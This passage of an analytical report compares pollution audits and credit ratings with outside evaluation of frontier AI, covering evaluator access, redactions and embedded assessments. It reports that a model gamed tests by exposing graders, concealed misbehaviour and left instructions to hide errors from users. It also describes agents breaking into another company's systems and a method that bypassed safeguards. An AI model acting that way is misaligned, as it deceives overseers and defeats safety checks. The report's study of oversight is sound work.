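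The evidence about the accuracy bonus, which began a year after the other changes, is weaker. The pollution levels auditors reported under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests the bonus made reports more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, which suggests that the back-checks had an effect of their own.

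The experiment is the best evidence that the way a firm hires, pays and checks its auditors can determine what they report. It offers much less support for the claim that a weak audit is worse than none. Every plant in the study was subject to some kind of audit, so Duflo and colleagues compared a weak audit with a stronger one. The old audits also did not persuade the regulator that the factories were clean. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use in enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry asked the courts to abolish the audits because the regulator did not follow them up. The old system wasted money and left the regulator without information it could have used.

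### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings had a much larger and more trusting audience. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, on a scale from AAA down to default. Investors originally paid for ratings, but by the early 1970s the borrowers, known as issuers, were paying instead. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, mention one explanation, that cheap photocopying had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Issuers want high ratings because high ratings lower their borrowing costs.

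Before the financial crisis, the agencies' fastest-growing business was rating securities made from home loans. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. Investors in the top tranche were repaid first, so it could get a AAA rating even if many of the loans were risky. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, banks then bought lower tranches from many pools and repackaged them as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which had their own tranches, some of them also rated AAA. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the commission's staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

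Issuers of mortgage securities could shop for ratings more easily than ordinary companies. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated essentially all corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the company paid, because they could work from companies' published accounts. But a bank selling a mortgage security could avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding the information an agency needed.

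The lower tranches of a pool absorb the first losses, which protects the AAA tranche above them. The thinner this cushion is, the more of the pool the bank can sell as AAA. In a 2007 memorandum discussed in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014), Raymond McDaniel, the head of Moody's, wrote that the market in some sectors "actually penalizes quality" because issuers gave their business to whichever agency asked for the thinnest cushion.

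*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) presents a mathematical model of the credit ratings market in which agencies can understate risk to win business, issuers can buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. An agency that inflates a rating can collect a fee now, because trusting investors will pay more for the security, but it risks losing future business if the security fails. In the model, agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when more investors are trusting or when the expected damage to their reputation is small.

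Bolton and colleagues also find that, in their model, two agencies can serve investors worse than one even if both follow the same rating policy, contrary to the common view that more competition would improve ratings. An issuer that dislikes its rating can't seek another if there is only one agency, but with two it can publish the better rating and hide the other, and trusting investors don't ask about the missing one. Bolton and colleagues suggest requiring issuers to pay before they learn the rating and making every rating public.

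That argument depends on trusting investors, but high ratings were also valuable because of regulation. American regulators let banks and insurers hold less capital against highly rated securities, and barred some pension and money market funds from holding low-rated ones. *Rating agencies in the face of regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) examines how such rules affect an agency's incentives.

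Without these rules, issuers would soon have no reason to buy ratings from an agency that gave everyone AAA. Investors would learn nothing from the rating, so they would pay no more for a AAA security than for any other. This limits how far an agency can lower its standards, even if issuers pay it. An earlier draft by Opp and colleagues found that the issuer-pays model could be sustainable, but that capital rules made it vulnerable.

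Suppose the capital a bank must hold against a $100 security costs it $2 a year if the security is rated BBB, but only 50 cents if it is rated AAA. The bank will accept up to $1.50 less in annual interest on the AAA security, even if it knows that the rating agency gives everyone AAA. The issuer can share that saving with the agency. In Opp and colleagues' model, if the regulatory advantage of a high rating is large enough, the agency stops investigating and sells inflated ratings. With a smaller advantage, ratings may become either more or less informative, but the volume of highly rated securities always goes up.

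This model qualifies the idea that weak audits do harm only if people believe them. The bank knows the rating is worthless but buys the security anyway, and holds too little capital against it because the rule accepts the rating. If the security fails, the losses may fall on depositors or taxpayers who never read the rating. An AI audit could have the same effect if a law gave developers some benefit for passing, even if customers and officials didn't trust the result.

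### What happened when a third agency grew

Becker and Milbourn tested the effect of competition using the growth of Fitch, long a distant third behind Moody's and S&P in rating corporate bonds. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn used data from 1995 to 2006 to check whether Moody's and S&P became more generous where Fitch's share had grown most.

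The larger agencies' ratings rose with Fitch's market share. An increase of one standard deviation in that share (about 14 percentage points) went with a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−, for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances, the figure fell to about one in nine, and the evidence was weaker.

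Ratings also became less informative. They explained less of the difference in bond yields, which are higher when investors see more risk, and they became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share.

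Since companies could not avoid a rating from Moody's or S&P, shopping is unlikely to explain these results. Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the reward for a good reputation, because an agency that expects to earn less in future has less reason to turn down business today. They also considered whether default was harder to predict in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. However, companies' accounts predicted default just as well in those industries as elsewhere, so the problem seems to have been with the ratings.

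Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, argued that unobserved differences between industries had distorted Becker and Milbourn's comparison. After correcting for these differences, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. This casts doubt on the claim that competition inflated ratings, but Becker and Milbourn also reported two other changes.

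Evidence from outside the United States gives the claim some support. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023) summarises a study which found that the large global agencies rated more strictly where they had more market power. S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose relative to those in other countries after American regulators recognised a Japanese competitor. For government debt, the effect seems to depend on the competitor. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that between 2000 and 2016, ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

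Competition between auditors does not always lower standards. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite a study of insurance companies in which a second rating agency improved the information available. But the evidence gives no reason to expect that adding auditors will by itself make audits stricter if the audited firms still pay for them.

### Conflicted agencies or mistaken ones

In June 2007, a stock analyst reported S&P's claim that "reputation is more important than revenues" (Becker and Milbourn). The next month, Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of securities backed by risky mortgages within a few days. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 collateralized debt obligations, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The rules that had increased demand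 for high ratings also made the collapse worse, because they forced some investors to sell securities that no longer counted as investment grade.

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 tranches of mortgage and other pooled securities that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008. Nearly a third of them had been rated AAA, the rating meant for the safest securities.

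These figures show that the ratings were badly wrong, but not why. The agencies said they had made an honest mistake. Weill (2010), in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that in early 2007 Moody's believed the mortgage securities it had rated were sufficiently protected. Weill was a senior manager at Moody's and had a motive to say so, but the explanation is not absurd. The agencies had little data on how the newer, riskier kinds of mortgage would perform when house prices fell across the country, so even an agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake.

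The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the credit rating agencies had let Wall Street influence their analysis, and it blamed financial incentives. Its chairman, Senator Carl Levin, pointed out that the three largest agencies' combined revenue had risen from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex securities. Rising revenue shows that they had a motive, but an honest agency's revenue would also have risen in a boom. The agencies' internal documents are stronger evidence. According to Insurance Journal (2011), they show that Moody's and S&P did not act on their own staff's warnings about the deteriorating mortgage market. But this evidence is limited too, since investigators who search a large company's files after a disaster will usually find that someone had predicted it.

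Statistical comparisons are a better test of whether bad models were the whole explanation. If they were, the errors should not have depended on how much money was at stake. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest otherwise. In the first, John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams at the same agency, one that rated new CDOs and was closer to the business side, and one that monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team's judgments were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. People at the agency therefore understood the risks better than its published ratings showed.

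In the second study, Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. An honest mistake about a company's finances would not depend on how much that company might spend on ratings. The study shows that issuer payment can bias ratings, but it doesn't show how much this contributed to the crisis, because it covered companies rather than mortgage securities.

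The evidence therefore points to a conflict of interest, but does not show what share of the bad ratings it caused. Both explanations can also apply to the same rating, because an agency that would lose business by adopting a stricter model has little reason to pay for one, and its analysts may then apply the old model in good faith. The Gujarat experiment separates incentives from ability more clearly, because the same audit firms reported differently at the same time under different arrangements.

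Issuers kept paying for their own credit ratings after the crisis. Insurance Journal noted that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law of 2010, did little to change this. Partnoy (2017) argues in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* that the law's rating reforms failed because regulators thwarted Congress's intent.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like factories in Gujarat and banks before 2008, AI developers usually choose who assesses them and can choose someone else next time. They also control most of the information an assessor needs, as the sellers of mortgage securities did, so even assessors they don't pay depend on their willingness to share it.

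The market for AI audits is much smaller, though, which has mixed effects. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, so each may provide a large share of an auditor's work. The auditor with ten clients in the earlier example would be honest if the chance of discovery was high enough. But an auditor with only two equal clients would immediately lose half its business by failing one. With income discounted at 10 percent a year, that costs more than losing both clients in ten years. An auditor who cared only about money would then pass an unsafe system even if discovery in ten years were certain.

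Many AI evaluators care about more than money, and some entered the field because they were worried about the technology. A developer might find these evaluators hard to influence, but because it chooses its own auditor, it can hire somebody else.

Having few auditors should make it harder to shop for a lenient one. A developer that has fallen out with one of three or four respected evaluators has few others to turn to, and customers may ask why the evaluator left. Duflo and colleagues expect concentrated audit markets to give auditors better incentives for this reason, although they cite recent American history as evidence that concentration is not enough without oversight. Unless the law requires an audit, a developer that expects a bad result can also decline to have one, because no outside evaluator can examine an unreleased model without the developer's help. Companies selling corporate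 bonds did not have this option, because Moody's and S&P would rate a bond whether or not the company wanted them to.

Auditors also need time to learn how a developer's systems and safeguards work. The Gujarat researchers could assign a new auditor at random because measuring pollution is much the same from one textile plant to the next. They note that keeping the same auditor for more than a year may make sense in more complex fields. A longer assignment helps the auditor understand the company, but the auditor may also become attached to it.

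The most serious difference is that AI auditors have no record of defaults against which to check their judgments. Becker and Milbourn could compare S&P's ratings with what happened three years later, across nearly 19,000 annual observations of companies. Only about 1 percent ended in default, but that was enough to test whether the ratings predicted default. Even in this market, feedback was slow, since many bonds are rated ten or twenty years before repayment is due.

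An AI auditor might examine five systems a year. Suppose that 30 percent of these are unsafe, and that an unsafe system which passes has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident that people trace back to it. After ten years, an auditor who passes 90 percent of unsafe systems would still have about a 50 percent chance of having no such accidents on record. An auditor who passes only 20 percent would have an 86 percent chance. Customers could not tell from a clean record whether an auditor was careful, and an unlucky careful auditor could look worse than a careless one. The public would therefore find it hard to learn which auditors are accurate and which are lenient, although developers who have seen the auditors at work may know exactly who is lenient.

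Back-checks can be used to judge auditors without waiting for accidents. The engineering colleges in Gujarat checked whether a second measurement agreed with the first, which they could do without knowing whether a factory had made anyone ill. A second team could similarly repeat an AI evaluator's tests on the same model. This would catch invented or careless results but not a poor test, because two honest teams using the same poor test would reach the same wrong conclusion. Pollution readings have a legal limit and a standard method, while experts still disagree about which tests show that an AI system is safe.

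## What outside evaluators of frontier AI can test, see and publish

A model's score on a safety test depends partly on the software, time and money that the evaluator gives it. An honest evaluator can therefore publish an accurate score and still leave customers with little idea of how the model will behave in use. Developers of frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) also often influence what evaluators see and publish.

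### Why a good result may not carry over to use

Early evaluators typed questions into a chatbot and judged the answers. Current models can use tools and work through a task in many steps. They do this with the help of software that OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls a "harness", which gives the model its tools, stores its progress and lets it retry failed steps. A model may finish a long task in one harness but not in a simpler one. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed the model's earlier work to help it keep track, so an evaluator who left out this feature would have underestimated the danger.

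The amount a tester can spend on running a model also affects the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, increased the budget in one cyberattack test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the largest budget. A score from such a test is a lower limit on what the model can do, and a criminal with more money than the tester may get further.

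A low success rate can also be misleading. Suppose a model completes an attack in 2 percent of attempts, and each attempt costs $10. An attacker who keeps trying would spend about $500 on average to succeed once. For this reason, OpenAI wants evaluators to consider reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

Evaluators who test a model's safeguards have to guess how hard a real attacker would try. AISI's experts found one method that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that reapplied the method at every turn. Testers who had tried only simple requests could have accurately reported that the model resisted them, but a customer would have been wrong to conclude that it also resists experts.

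A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring. The score may be too low because some tasks are impossible or because the model refused tasks it could have done. It may be too high if the model saw the answers in training. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI recommends that evaluators check every test for such problems and explain how they dealt with them. Its advice would tend to make its own models look more capable, which could raise alarm but also help sales.

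### From 11 hours to more than 270

In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to measure a model's "time horizon". It gives the model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which the model would succeed half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In some cases, it hid code in its draft answers to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

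METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate then had no results.

It is unclear which of these methods is right. A model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may underestimate it. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although breaking into a hidden grading system also takes some skill. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. A month earlier, OpenAI had described a milder case of the same problem, in which METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from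 about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified successes that the model had obtained by exploiting shortcuts.

Even so, METR said it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this judgment largely on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Someone told only that an outside evaluator had found the model below the threshold would probably assume that the evaluator had measured this.

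METR was open about this and about its contract. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The warning appeared in a footnote, and a press release or headline could easily omit it.

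The model had also tried to conceal misbehaviour, but METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the incidents. METR said it might worry more about a later model that appeared to misbehave much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. It added that traditional pre-release testing can't establish whether a model has learned to do this, because the answer depends on the company's internal systems.

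### What each kind of access allows

An evaluator with black-box access sends requests to a model and reads its answers, much as a customer does. An evaluator who gets the model to do something dangerous this way has proved that it can. Failing to do so is much weaker evidence that the model cannot, because the evaluator may not have found the right request.

White-box access lets an evaluator examine a model's internal calculations or train the model further. Further training can bring out abilities that ordinary requests do not. When METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested an early version of GPT-4, it said that no one could reliably judge the final version's dangerous abilities until ARC Evals had experimented on that version, including by training it further itself. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes this caveat.

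An evaluator with documentary access can read internal records and question employees. METR (2025) reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, using existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key staff. When METR (2026) later reviewed the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic showed it the unredacted text so that METR could judge whether the redactions were justified.

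Evaluators often get a mixture of kinds of access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the finished model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about its practices. This is more than a customer gets, but METR could not use it to check most of what OpenAI said about itself.

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being checked. If a company claims to monitor every use of its models by its own staff and software, an evaluator has to look at the monitoring records, because testing the model cannot confirm or refute the claim. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks also cannot be assessed by testing the model alone. Some of the worst could arise while a company is using a model internally, long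 before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually tested models, so their tests could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do this kind of embedded work, but OpenAI's own findings support it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who saw only the finished model might never have seen those instructions.

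Even evaluators who are allowed to see everything need enough time to examine it. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. According to Mother Jones, there was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

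### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and giving them some of the access that employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. The accord is one page long, and Trump has called it "morally binding".

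Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is assessing, and another might leave the largest risks out of scope. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from the stricter rules she wants, but she describes the gap accurately.

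When OpenAI announced its embedded assessors in November, it said they supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's more demanding promise. He thinks OpenAI plausibly met the accord's terms. Those terms are so vague that a company could meet them by doing much less.

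### Who decides what evaluators publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of October 5, the companies still wanted strict editorial control. One of the two people said that Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by October 8.

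Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

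The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator may learn how a company trains a model worth billions of dollars. But judging risk can require the same information. If an evaluator concludes that a training method encourages deception, for example, readers can't assess the claim without knowing something about the method. Reuters saw a contract, of a type already in use, that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

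*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a proposal from the Canadian government department ISED, instead recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default. Under the proposal, they would publish enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. An evaluator who has to remove the evidence behind a conclusion may be unable to meet that standard.

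Developers can also influence a report without removing anything from it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident after OpenAI commented on a draft. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been lost. But, unusually for evaluators, they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected what they wrote and redacted. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

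### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was sorting its outside evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact their reports. Those in the top tier have access close to an employee's and publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

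METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

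Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Under the June contract with OpenAI, by contrast, the company had legal power over some conclusions, and METR had to trust it not to use that power.

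Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, who have legal authority, METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

The lower tiers resemble older arrangements. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs permission to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. New evaluators might well earn trust this way, but the arrangement also gives SecureBio a reason not to upset Anthropic in its review.

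Anthropic has also named Faculty as an evaluator, whose work includes adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended. Faculty is part of Accenture, a consulting company that makes money helping businesses adopt AI. An evaluator with a parent company like this may have more at stake than its fee, because a harsh report could damage a business relationship worth far more. Nobody has shown that this has affected Faculty's work, which had barely begun. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

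### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four have different tasks and very different amounts of time.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month engagement with OpenAI, the longest of those with a stated length. Six Apollo staff will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. Apollo will see relevant code, data and training results, and can query unfinished versions of the models. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, but has agreed not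 to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

Apollo's staff can speak to employees on a list that OpenAI chooses, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule makes it hard for an employee to report a problem without the company knowing. The day before Anthropic announced its tiers, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

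Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

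Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in more detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will study how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read their raw reasoning. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, where Apollo expects some of the worst risks to appear first. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

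METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

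Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training, which is the clearest example of white-box access in the group. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may help OpenAI make its models safer, but this would not give the public an independent judgment of them.

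The table compares the main terms at both companies.

| Assessor and company | Who pays | Who chooses staff and interviewees | What the assessor sees | Who can redact | Can the assessor disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR freely | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams see | Anthropic, in narrow categories | Yes, and METR can dispute them |
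| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication | Unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI chooses interviewees, and Apollo can suggest some | Code, data, training results and unfinished models, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions | Yes, and Apollo can explain their effect |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and the researchers they speak to | A few models, selected tests and records, safety case documents | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private | Yes, if they meaningfully affect the conclusions |
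| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unfinished models and records from one training run | OpenAI, for confidential information | Yes for major redactions, under OpenAI's stated practice |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI, for confidential information | Yes for major redactions, under OpenAI's stated practice |

Transluce takes no fee, so the usual worry about evaluators being paid by their clients applies to it only weakly. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, according to its own list of updates, so it should be able to survive losing a client. But OpenAI and Anthropic still choose their assessors, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. Transluce also hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, but the two have not yet settled the terms. Like SecureBio, it will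 therefore be writing its first report while its next assignment is uncertain.

### Why it matters whether evaluators can mention a refusal

Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as essential. Such disclosures can change what a reader should believe, even when evaluators did not get the access they wanted.

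Suppose 70 percent of systems are safe, as in the earlier example, and an evaluator asks each developer for certain records. Developers refuse for 20 percent of safe systems, usually to protect trade secrets, and for 60 percent of unsafe ones. If the evaluator reports a refusal, a reader should lower their estimate of the chance that the system is safe from 70 percent to 44 percent (14 out of 32). If the evaluator reports that the developer handed over the records, the estimate should rise to 82 percent (56 out of 68), even before anyone reads them. If the evaluator must keep quiet about refusals, the reader's estimate stays at 70 percent. The developer also loses a reason to cooperate, because refusing no longer hurts its public reputation.

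Readers can learn something about a particular model from a developer's refusal to share records only if the developer sometimes agrees to share them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack, where employees message one another. If a company refuses the same records to everybody, the evaluator can only warn readers that there is a gap.

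Readers also have to take a warning about missing evidence seriously, and they may not give it enough weight. In the experiments on conflicted advisers, people did not correct enough for a bias even though researchers had told them about it.

### The evaluators' letter and the dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, they want independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies, and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close to meeting the conditions on control and access. OpenAI's terms are further from meeting them, and Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

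OpenAI added to the suspicion by dismissing three safety employees who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the investigators' technical contact. According to Mowshowitz, the company's stated reason was that the three had shared information improperly while working with outsiders on safety.

The former employees, by contrast, believe that OpenAI is retreating from its promise to outside evaluators, and that the November terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised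 employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI responded to criticism of the November program by saying that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally.

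The dismissed employees' description of the access agrees with what the assessors have published, so the gap between the promise and the agreements is well established. OpenAI's reasons for the gap are a matter of opinion, and people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. They also cannot know what OpenAI will offer next year. Regardless of who was right about the dismissals, they may also affect the assessments, because an employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs over contacts with outsiders will probably be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

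### How much the access has improved

Even the narrower agreements give evaluators more than they had before. After testing early models, METR described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It said the companies had given it some non-public access and computing credits, but that it had no formal arrangements or commitment to continued access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) still described outside assessment as testing that could confirm, or add evidence to, the company's own claims about a model's abilities and safeguards.

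Outside evaluators gained more access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI within their companies. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers then approved which non-public information could appear in the public version. By November, according to OpenAI, its assessors were to see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

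Some of this work has found faults. In March, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI with a Redwood employee. Outsiders could not have found these weaknesses by testing a finished model, and the companies could start to repair them even if no customer read the reports.

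Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI agreements for this reason but insists they do not fulfil Altman's promise. He also points out that none of the four assessors will do what he considers an embedded evaluator's main job, checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR argued in June that it was useful to try out third-party evaluation without the extra friction of formal oversight. Both positions make sense if everyone treats these projects as experiments, but they are harder to defend if a company presents them as proof that it has met its obligations under the accord.

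Most of the early results concern Anthropic. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and published the reviews on October 20 and November 5. By November 23, METR had not listed a report from its new assessment of OpenAI's training run, and Transluce's team was not due to arrive until December.

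## How firms respond to requirements that are easy to meet

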